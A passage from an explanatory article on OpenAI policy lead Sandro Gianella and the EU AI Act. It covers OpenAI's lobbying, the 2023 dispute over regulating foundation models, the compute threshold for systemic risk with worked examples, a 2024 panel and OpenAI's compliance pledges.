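# Sandro Gianella's public statements on the EU AI Act

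## Gianella's role at OpenAI and the law he spoke about

Sandro Gianella led European policy work at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, from mid-2023 until early 2026. His job was to represent the company before governments and regulators. During that time, the European Union finished negotiating the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, adopted it, and began to apply it in stages. When Gianella spoke about the Act, he was working for a company that has to comply with it.

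### His posts

Gianella worked in technology policy before joining OpenAI. According to the biographies in IGF (2025), which the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum published for its June meeting, he followed the G7 and G20 summits as an analyst, worked on technology regulation at Google, and then built the public policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the payments company Stripe. He still held the Stripe post on 15 February 2023, when he spoke about payments in government services at the World Government Summit in Dubai. According to the summit's speaker page, *Sandro Gianella*, he had been at Stripe for more than five years. The IGF biographies date his arrival at OpenAI to mid-2023.

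Gianella's territory at OpenAI grew. An undated biography from the start-up conference Slush lists only Europe. In April 2024 he described himself as head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East, and by June 2025 his region also included Central Asia.

The April 2024 description is Gianella's own, from his entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024). He registered in his own name and listed one legislative project, the AI Act and its implementation in Germany. He reported that the work took a tenth of a full-time job in 2023, with spending of no more than €10,000. Those figures cover only lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, so they exclude any work OpenAI did in Brussels.

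OpenAI's Irish subsidiary later took over the entry. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht* of December 2025 still lists Gianella first among four named lobbyists, and in it the company gives its aim on the Act as "innovative and competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht* of August 2026 lists six lobbyists and no longer includes him. It now includes Tom Duff Gordon. People Matters' *OpenAI appoints Tom Duff Gordon to lead EMEA policy* reported that OpenAI had made him head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

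Gianella stayed at the company. SLEEK's *OpenAI Behind the Scenes*, a 2026 magazine interview, introduces him as a senior member of the International Strategy team. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *International Strategy & Operations Lead*, describes the team as supporting the growth and management of the business outside the United States, which is commercial work. In the interview, he talks about jobs, schools and hallucinations (false answers that a model gives as fact), but not about the AI Act.

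The evidence for his views on the Act comes from four kinds of source. Transcripts of public events, mainly one from Stockholm in June 2024 and one from the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, give his words in context. Press quotations give only the sentence or two that a journalist picked. Event listings, such as AIDAQ's *Sandro Gianella* for a panel on systemic risk and the Act's Code of Practice (voluntary rules for makers of general-purpose models), show only that organisers announced him for an event on that subject. Statements in OpenAI's name show the company's position, but he may not have written them or agreed with them.

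### How the EU makes a law, and what this one requires

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each work out their own amendments. The proposal becomes law only if both adopt the same text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council settled its version in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its version on 14 June 2023, around the time Gianella changed jobs.

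Negotiators then reconcile the versions in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings between the three institutions. The members of Parliament in charge of the file speak for Parliament. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency speaks for the member states, within a mandate it must renew with them whenever it wants to concede something. The Commission defends its proposal and brokers compromises. Everyone works from a four-column table that shows the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's texts, with the last column filled in as the negotiators agree. Their deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council each formally vote to approve it. Outsiders learn about the talks mostly from leaks and press briefings, so much of the late-2023 argument over foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, reached the public second-hand.

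The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. It bans a few practices. OpenAI's customer guidance page, *EU AI Act*, gives as examples using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation, and live biometric identification of people in public places for law enforcement, both with narrow exceptions.

High-risk uses are legal but heavily regulated. An annex to the Act lists most of them by field, including software that screens job applicants or evaluates students. The provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before going on sale, the system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against all these requirements and is often carried out by the provider itself.

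For some other uses, the Act requires only disclosure. A chatbot's provider has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to label it. The Act adds almost no new duties for spam filters, video games and most other software that uses AI.

All this assumes that somebody can say what a system is for. That is easy for a program that ranks job applicants. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no particular purpose. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a contract and rank applicants, depending on what a customer asks. If the law treats the model as high-risk because some customer might use it to rank applicants, the heaviest duties also apply when it is used for translation. Regulating only the customer would put the duties on a firm that did not train the model and cannot repair it.

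The US government pressed the first half of that dilemma on the EU in an informal position paper of October 2022. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the paper as saying that suppliers of general-purpose AI may have "limited visibility" of how others later use their systems, so risk-management duties would be burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet. The point is fair, but customers also have limited visibility of how the supplier built the model, and some risks start during that process.

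ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). France had already proposed articles on general-purpose systems in June 2022, while it held the Council presidency. ChatGPT turned a drafting question for specialists into the law's main public issue. The legislators eventually added a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI models, the final law's term for foundation models, alongside the rules on uses.

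### What OpenAI wanted before Gianella arrived

OpenAI was talking to the Commission before ChatGPT existed. In response to *Exchanges with OpenAI*, da Silva's public request for documents, the Commission released records that include reports of meetings in April 2022, June 2022 and March 2023. Perrigo (2023), in the *TIME* investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described the June 2022 meeting using the official record and an unnamed Commission source. Three OpenAI employees came to Brussels worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. The source recalled that they "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

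They did so three months later, in September 2022, when OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page document, *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which *TIME* obtained and published. The company used it to praise the Act's aims and ask for changes in four places.

The first concerned general-purpose systems. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", OpenAI wrote of the language model it then sold, though it granted that customers could put it to high-risk uses. The French draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this penalized companies for looking for misuse, since they would find it and lose an exemption they could have kept by not looking. It proposed to exempt providers that excluded high-risk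 uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

The objection was good, but the remedy was weaker because the proposed wording did not require anyone outside the company to check the assessment or the measures. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

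OpenAI also opposed an amendment in Parliament that would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text that a reader could mistake for a human's. Under that wording, GPT-3 would have been high-risk regardless of its use, and the company's image generator, DALL·E, might have been too under a parallel clause on audio and video. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to rely on the Act's labelling duties instead.

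Third, OpenAI asked for an exception for changes that reduce risk. The draft required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", and the company feared that this would delay safety fixes, such as updating a hate speech filter to catch new slurs. It accepted that a provider should roll back a change that turned out to do harm. In a footnote, it conceded that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might not need such assessments at all.

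Finally, OpenAI wanted narrower wording for high-risk uses in employment and education. It agreed that a system that makes hiring decisions, or serves as a main input to them, belongs on the high-risk list. It did not want the list to cover a tool that helps a recruiter write a job description, or one that drafts exam questions for a teacher to edit. It also supported a fast procedure for adding new high-risk uses and giving the Commission the power to remove others.

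The paper would mainly have moved duties from the company that builds a model to the companies that apply it, which Microsoft and Google were also lobbying for. It did not oppose regulation in general. Much of what it asked for was adopted. Perrigo found that the text Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer contained the amendment on human-like text or the suggestion that general-purpose systems are high-risk in themselves. Makers of foundation models got a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and preventing illegal output, and a spokesperson said that OpenAI had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups.

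*TIME* called the June text final, but it was Parliament's opening position for the trilogue, where negotiators were still disputing the duties of model makers six months later. And since Microsoft, Google and the US government were all pushing for similar changes, nobody can tell how much OpenAI influenced the result. The narrower gain, on tools that merely assist a human decision, did last. Under the final Act, most listed systems can avoid the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision.

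Before *TIME* published the paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had quarrelled publicly with the EU. On 16 May 2023 he urged the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. According to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023), when asked about the AI Act at University College London eight days later, he said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," and added that OpenAI would try but that there were technical limits. He told Reuters that the current draft was over-regulation.

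Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, responded by accusing OpenAI of blackmail, AP reported. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of Parliament who worked on the Act, replied that systems that could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety were not fit for the European market, The Decoder (2023) reported. On 26 May Altman wrote that the company was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

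Critics linked the two episodes. Leufer complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but objected as soon as anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. Chander said the company, like others in the industry, had used talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that EU policymakers had requested the 2022 paper, that the draft had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

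The dates help OpenAI a little, because it wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, about an earlier draft and a weaker model. The paper therefore does not show the company contradicting in private what it was telling the public that same month. Altman's London remark is harder to explain. According to Quartz, Parliament then wanted three things from models like GPT: disclosure that content is AI-generated, design that prevents illegal content, and published summaries of copyrighted training data. A licence that a government can revoke is a heavier burden than any of these. His two positions are consistent only if he was really objecting to the high-risk label. ITPro reported that GPT-4 still faced that label under the proposals, but Parliament's text of three weeks later did not attach it to such models.

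All of these events happened before Gianella joined OpenAI. He was at Stripe when OpenAI met the Commission in 2022 and when it sent the white paper, and no source connects him with Altman's remark. *TIME* published its investigation on 20 June 2023, around the time he took over OpenAI's relations with European governments.

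## Late 2023: whether the Act should regulate foundation models

Gianella's first autumn at OpenAI coincided with the part of the negotiations that mattered most to the company. Parliament, the member states and the Commission had to decide whether the Act should regulate foundation models themselves, such as GPT-4, or only products that use them, such as ChatGPT. In November 2023, disagreement over this question nearly prevented the law from passing.

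### How the talks broke down

In June, Parliament had voted for duties on every foundation model. After the trilogue of 24 October, its negotiators moved to a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, according to a chronology by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November. Under it, every provider would have to document its model's capabilities and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

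On 9 November, the member states split in a Council working party, where France, Germany and Italy led the opposition to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of the talks two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, said that when he left the room that Friday, 10 November, he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

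By 18 November France, Germany and Italy had put their opposition in writing in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer describes a model's capabilities and limits, with details such as its number of parameters, its intended use and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

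The paper proposed no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment. The paper did not say how long the observation period would last. Until it ended, the main risk for a developer that published a model card with little detail would be bad publicity.

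On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". It required model cards from all providers and extra monitoring for models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first measure by computing power. It also provided for non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions.

This became the basis for the talks, but Parliament would accept codes only in addition to binding transparency duties, Digital Watch reported. When the negotiators met again on 27 November, Parliament offered to combine a code with basic obligations for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for the riskiest. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The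 last planned trilogue was nine days away, and European elections were due in June 2024.

### Altman's dismissal as an argument

Supporters of binding rules could cite OpenAI's troubles as an example. On 17 November, the day before the three governments circulated their paper, the company's board fired Sam Altman. Employees threatened a mass resignation, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and he returned as chief executive within days.

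While Altman still seemed to be on his way to Microsoft, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Reuters that the affair showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders." Fortune carried the report as *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, said the affair showed the danger of depending on a few opaque companies. Gary Marcus, an AI expert at New York University, wrote that companies could not be trusted to regulate AI when their internal governance was so conflicted.

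Marcus's point still held after Altman returned, because OpenAI's board had used its strongest power over its chief executive, firing him, and could not keep him out. The episode is evidence against voluntary commitments in general, but it does not help decide whether binding duties should fall on the maker of a model or on the companies that apply it.

### Models or uses

The three governments argued that the law should regulate AI's applications because that is where the risks lie. According to DailyAI, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology". OpenAI had made a similar argument in its 2022 paper. The Act already had rules for high-risk uses, and the governments believed that separate rules for models would undermine its risk-based approach.

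In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) answered that if the law leaves out the model, the burden shifts to the companies that build on it, and a thousand of them have to fix the same fault separately. The developer can fix the fault once, at the source, and is therefore what economics calls the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Weak security in a model, for example, can open a back door into many products.

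Hacker also pointed to malware and to chemical and biological terrorism. A law that regulates only uses would have trouble covering these, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is not selling a product on the high-risk list, such as a hiring tool. His argument is weaker where the harm depends on the setting. A firm that uses a tool to rank job applicants may be better placed than OpenAI to find out whether the tool discriminates there. That is a reason to keep the rules on uses as well, which Parliament never proposed to drop.

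The governments also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany feared that rules on foundation models would hold them back as they tried to catch up with American and Chinese rivals. Both were well connected. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the company's lobbying.

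The tiered approach had an advantage for these two companies, because the stricter duties would mostly have fallen on their American competitors. But The Decoder reported that the three governments worried customers might think smaller European providers less safe if only the large ones had to follow a code. A start-up that hopes to match OpenAI also has to expect that it will eventually cross any threshold OpenAI has crossed.

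Hacker responded to the worry about costs by citing a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models a step below GPT-4. The forecast is not conclusive, because nobody had yet had to follow the rules, but the true cost would have to be many times higher to determine whether Mistral could compete.

The governments' remaining objection was that the proposed norms were untested. Voss answered that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If he was right, the two sides disagreed more about whether developers' duties should be enforceable than about what those duties should be.

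Companies including Apple, Google and SAP signed a letter backing the three governments, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Europe's creative industries wanted rules on models, largely to find out whose work the developers had trained on. Amnesty International urged the three governments to stop delaying the law. Bareis recounts in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that on 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure".

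### The panel in Helsinki

During the deadlock, Gianella sat on a panel at Slush 2023, held in Helsinki on 30 November and 1 December, with Peter Sarlin, head of the Finnish company Silo AI, and Luis Viegas Cardoso, a digital adviser at the Commission. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* questioned them. Pitkälä (2023) published a summary of the panel, produced by an automatic note-taking tool, in *Policymakers x Founders*. The summary covers the AI Act, the burden it might place on start-ups, and the risk that a lack of rules would put off investors, but does not attribute any of these points to a speaker. No quotation of Gianella from October to December 2023 has surfaced, from this panel or in the press, so his view of the dispute at the time is unknown.

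On the main stage at the same conference, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said he saw the need to regulate the use of generative AI but wanted a more nuanced approach than the strict one in the current text, according to Maddyness' *If we had a shot every time AI was mentioned* (2023).

### The deal of 8 December

The final trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December, and negotiators resolved the dispute over foundation models, which had blocked the talks for a month, among the first issues. By early Thursday they had agreed on controls for tools such as ChatGPT, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, whose report ran in Fortune (2023). Biometric surveillance took longer. The three institutions announced a deal late on Friday 8 December, after 37 hours of negotiation according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023).

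The compromise has two tiers. All providers of general-purpose AI models have basic duties, mainly to document how they trained the model, summarise the training data and respect copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. France, Germany and Italy had opposed both the tiers and the binding rules.

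Model providers did get some concessions in return. They could show that they complied by following a code of practice, though those that didn't follow it would have to prove compliance to the Commission in some other way. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) describes terms that exempted free and open-source models from the basic duties unless they posed a systemic risk. This exemption was valuable to Mistral, which had built its strategy on open-source models. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state, said Mistral would probably not have to meet the general-purpose rules for now because it was still in a research and development phase. That relief could not last long, because Mistral wanted to sell its models.

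### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The negotiators needed a test for systemic risk that officials could apply without studying each model in depth, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Deutsch's report gave the figure as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but the Act's threshold is the total number of operations over the whole of training.

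A common rule of thumb gives the total for a large language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

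6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model is 20% above the threshold, so its provider would have the extra duties. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends on both its size and the amount of training data, and a developer that plans its training run can work out the result in advance.

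Computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the Act allows for error in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not amount to one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using evidence such as the number of business users. Article 51, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also lets the Commission change the threshold, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

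Hacker thought the threshold was ten times too high. He wanted it at 10^24, which he said would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, models already on the market that in his view showed systemic risks. He wrote that the basic duties below the threshold were "extremely toothless" because they required neither cybersecurity nor safety testing. According to experts who spoke to Deutsch, GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically have qualified for the upper tier in December 2023. Hacker thought Google's Gemini and one or two others might also qualify. OpenAI had not published how much computation it had used to train GPT-4, so these were outside estimates. The deal was still provisional, so no provider had duties under it yet. But OpenAI, Gianella's employer, was the company most clearly in line for the strictest duties the negotiators had agreed on for models.

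### What OpenAI got

The Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which was OpenAI's main request in 2022. GPT-3, the model the company was defending then, would also have fallen below the threshold for the upper tier. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

OpenAI did not get the exemption it had proposed for providers that ruled out high-risk uses and monitored for misuse themselves. Under the deal, a provider's duties depend on the model it makes, even if its terms of use forbid high-risk uses. The three-country paper would have required less of OpenAI, since GPT-4 would have needed only a model card, with no penalties at first. The deal was closer to the special oversight of the most powerful systems that Altman had urged the US Senate to adopt in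 May, though the EU did not require a licence.

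## 2024: the Act is adopted and OpenAI promises to comply

The December deal still needed two formal votes. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the member states' approval to 21 May. Both institutions signed the Act on 13 June, and the EU published it on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August, as the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) announced.

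At that point nobody had to do anything yet, because the duties were to start in stages. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German body concerned with safety standards, sets out the main dates. The original calendar was:

| Date | What would start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
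| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties, including those for most high-risk systems |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market, and for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices |

The EU postponed the dates for high-risk systems in 2026. For general-purpose models, the European Commission (2024) expected to finish the Code of Practice by April 2025, which would have given companies about four months to prepare.

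Gianella is not known to have commented to the press on the Act's adoption. He did discuss regulation that summer at a conference for investors.

### The Stockholm panel

In June 2024 Gianella spoke on a panel about "purposeful investing" in AI at a Stockholm symposium of the Family Office Alliance, a network of firms that manage wealthy families' money. The other panelists were Dorothy Chou, who led policy at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and Nina Rawal, who invests in health companies. The moderator, Sarah Chen-Spellings, published the transcript, *Beyond ChatGPT* (2024), on the website of her podcast, Billion Dollar Moves, on 27 June.

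The panel transcript is the fullest record found of Gianella's views on regulation, but neither he nor anyone else on the panel named the AI Act, which the Council had approved a month earlier. He spoke about regulation in general, so any comparison with the Act's duties is an interpretation. The website also credits him with a line about being close to the work and "not worried", but that line is not in the transcript.

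### ChatGPT and the public debate

Gianella argued for letting many people use the technology. He said that users learn what it does badly and tell the company about biases and hallucinations, and that regulators can then have a conversation that "feels more grounded". His example was the launch of ChatGPT. Developers could already build on the underlying model, GPT-3.5, but OpenAI wondered why so few did and thought an easier interface might help. The day before the release, a colleague wrote on Slack that hardly anyone would notice.

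The history of the Act partly supports him, since ChatGPT had made general-purpose systems a public issue. But Haber (2024) wrote in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* that ChatGPT almost derailed the law.

A critic would answer that users notice only some faults. A lawyer can spot an invented court case, but a job applicant cannot tell from one rejection that a model ranks women lower. Public release is also a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make weapons. The Act's final text, published by the Council of the EU, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, in particular before first putting them on the market, and to report serious incidents afterwards.

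Gianella's own example supports the same point. OpenAI showed the public what its video model, Sora, could do but held back the product while it talked to filmmakers and artists. Chou said DeepMind had delayed its first language-model paper until it could publish a list of potential harms at the same time.

Later, answering a question from the audience, Gianella called ChatGPT's popularity "slightly worrying on the regulatory front" because people might take that one application for the purpose of the whole technology. This concern is in tension with his case for wide use. Most people's experience of the technology was with ChatGPT, so using that experience to ground the debate would also narrow it.

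The point is a sound warning to lawmakers, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model avoids the mistake. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider sells it. The duties for systemic risk apply whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product.

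Gianella also said that he still viewed ChatGPT as a "research preview". The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only until they go on the market. OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions, so that exclusion would not apply.

### Existing law and elected governments

Chen-Spellings asked who should set the rules, and mentioned the suspicion that companies like OpenAI welcome regulation because it weeds out competitors. Gianella did not address this suspicion. He said existing legislation could often provide the guardrails for today's harms. If models later reached "PhD level capabilities across most domains", he said, that would raise economic and social questions on which governments should have a say, because people elect them to do so.

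Others had made the first point about the Act itself. At a German Science Media Center (2024) briefing in January, an expert said that the Act had to fit with many overlapping rules on medical devices, banking, lending and insurance, and that it did not yet fit well. The Act makes some allowance for this. When EU product law already requires a safety assessment, the check on the product's AI becomes part of that assessment. A model built into a very large online platform normally counts as meeting the Act's risk-management duties if the platform follows the EU's existing rules on the same risks.

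The 2026 amendment went further by creating a way to limit the Act's application where sector-specific law has similar requirements for AI, according to the Council of the EU. This is some evidence that the 2024 text left overlaps.

Existing law is less useful for regulating companies that make models. An employer may be liable for a hiring tool that discriminates, but it needs to know how the underlying model behaves. The Act requires the model's provider to give information on its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. Rules on lending or medical devices also give OpenAI no reason to test whether a general model can help with cyberattacks. Gianella said only that legislation "often" exists, which allows for gaps, but he did not name any.

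His second point was weaker than it may sound, because having a say does not mean making the decision. As an example of the values that models should follow, he cited the Model Spec, which OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier and which sets out how the company wants its models to behave when objectives conflict. OpenAI wrote it before inviting public debate. The company had also tried to influence what governments decided, as Perrigo showed in his account of its lobbying on the Act. A company can lobby and still respect the result, but the lobbying meant that governments were not forming their views alone.

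The Act leaves much to unelected officials and the companies. The Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, organises the codes of practice that turn broad duties into specific measures. It can invite all providers of these models to help write the codes. Gstrein and colleagues counted democratic legitimacy among the Act's unresolved questions.

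Gianella held similar views on the largest social questions to Dragoș Tudorache, who led the negotiations on the Act for Parliament with Brando Benifei. In the debate before the March vote, Tudorache said that AI would force Europeans to rethink education, labour markets and warfare, and that much of this work went beyond the Act. The law sets conditions for software that screens job applicants, but does not address what should happen if models can do the job.

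### Whether more capable models are safer

Chen-Spellings also asked whether the industry had dealt with the 2023 warnings that AI might cause human extinction. Gianella replied that people often pose a "false dichotomy" between making models more capable and stopping to keep them safe. He said that the more one talks to researchers, the more they think capability and a better understanding of the models go together, and he expected more capable models to be safer too. He pointed to work at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

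That work shows the value of understanding a model, but a company can train a larger, more capable model without understanding it any better. The researchers he cited also worked for laboratories that wanted to build more capable models.

He gave a better example when discussing the Model Spec. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a mental illness. The easy way to avoid liability is to have the model refuse. A more capable model might recognise that the person needs help, respond with empathy and point to reliable information.

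In that case capability reduces accidental harm, but it can increase deliberate harm, because a model that knows more chemistry is also more useful to a poisoner unless its safeguards improve too. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", so its extra duties for the most capable models rest on the idea that capability can add to risk.

Gianella's view is compatible with those duties. A more capable model can make fewer mistakes for ordinary users and still need stricter testing. In the same answer, he also spoke about guardrails, responsible release and the new government institutes that test models. But he gave no evidence that safety improves as fast as capability, and his argument cannot justify lighter duties without it.

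### A market for testing

Gianella offered his most specific idea about regulation in his closing advice to the investors. He said AI companies had started red teaming, attacking their own models to find faults, before any law required it. As the models improved, experts who could test them in each field became harder to find. He suggested that regulation could be a "nudge" that created demand for testing and so made testing firms a good investment. Third-party tests would also help hold companies like his own accountable.

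The Act creates part of that demand. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, the legal term for much the same practice. However, the preamble allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Outside firms may get little business from the rule if a provider's own staff can do all the testing.

The legislators deliberately limited outside assessment of high-risk systems. Providers generally check their own systems, except biometric ones. In the preamble, the legislators justified this limit, "at least in an initial phase", by citing the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks. In effect, they were waiting for the testing profession to develop before relying on it more. By Gianella's reasoning, it will develop faster if the law first creates customers for it. His argument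 therefore supports a stricter rule than the Act's, although he spoke of incentives and did not ask for compulsory outside tests.

Testers who depend on AI companies for work also have a reason not to upset them, a weakness of the market that he did not discuss. How serious this is depends on who chooses the testers, who pays them, and whether the results become public. The government institutes he had mentioned avoid some of this problem but would have to compete for the same scarce experts.

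### Chou's criticism of compute thresholds

On the panel, Chou said that companies had to report to governments if they trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that this figure was "not really meaningful when everything is becoming more efficient". The threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Act's threshold is ten times lower, but the same objection applies to it.

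Suppose, purely as an illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of capability every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would then take:

- 5 × 10^24 after one year
- 2.5 × 10^24 after two years
- 1.25 × 10^24 after three years

The later model would be just as capable, but the Act would no longer presume that it posed a systemic risk. Cheaper hardware would also let more developers exceed the Act's threshold with models that were no longer exceptional.

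The drafters foresaw this, so the Commission is supposed to change the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary, and a scientific panel can alert it to models the threshold misses. These remedies work only if the Commission keeps up with the technology, and Gstrein and colleagues also listed future-proofing among their doubts about the Act.

Computation has the advantage that a developer can estimate it in advance. The Act therefore requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

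Chou described a practice from computer security rather than proposing another measure. Researchers report a flaw privately, and the company has 90 days to fix it before they publish. She granted that some AI problems might need three more years of research. Gianella did not comment on thresholds in the discussion.

### What OpenAI promised

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, OpenAI said in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) that it was committed to complying, both because the law required it and because the Act's goal matched its mission of developing safe AI. The Italian news agency ANSA reported the promise two weeks later in *OpenAI says committed to respecting new EU AI law* (2024). Promising to obey the law was a small concession, but it was a clear change of tone from May 2023, when Altman had said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not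 comply.

Most of the primer explains the Act to OpenAI's customers. It warns them that they can become providers themselves, with heavier duties, if they put their own trademark on an AI system or modify it in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI counted itself among the providers of general-purpose models and listed their duties, along with the extra ones for models above the systemic-risk threshold, but did not say which of its own models, if any, were above it. It also noted that further guidance would have to define how the law applied to models like its own, so it was promising to meet some duties before anyone had settled the details.

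On 25 September 2024, OpenAI signed the three core commitments of the AI Pact. Casus Consulting's *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act Enters into Force* describes the Pact as a Commission initiative that invites developers to adopt key duties voluntarily before the legal deadlines. OpenAI pledged to:

- adopt a strategy for governing AI and work towards compliance with the Act
- identify, as far as feasible, which systems it provided or used in areas the Act would treat as high-risk
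- promote knowledge of AI among its staff and others who operate AI systems on its behalf

The third pledge came only slightly before the Act made a similar effort compulsory in February 2025. The second committed OpenAI to looking for high-risk uses, which touched on its old dispute over general-purpose systems, but the words "to the extent feasible" let the company decide how hard to look. None of the three required OpenAI to test its models for systemic risks, report serious incidents or publish a summary of its training data. The Act would not require these until August 2025.

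## 2025 and 2026: the Code of Practice, calls for delay and the start of enforcement

The duties that OpenAI's 2024 pledges had left out took effect on 2 August 2025. By then the EU had missed its own deadline for explaining how to meet them, and the heads of dozens of European companies had asked it to suspend much of the law.

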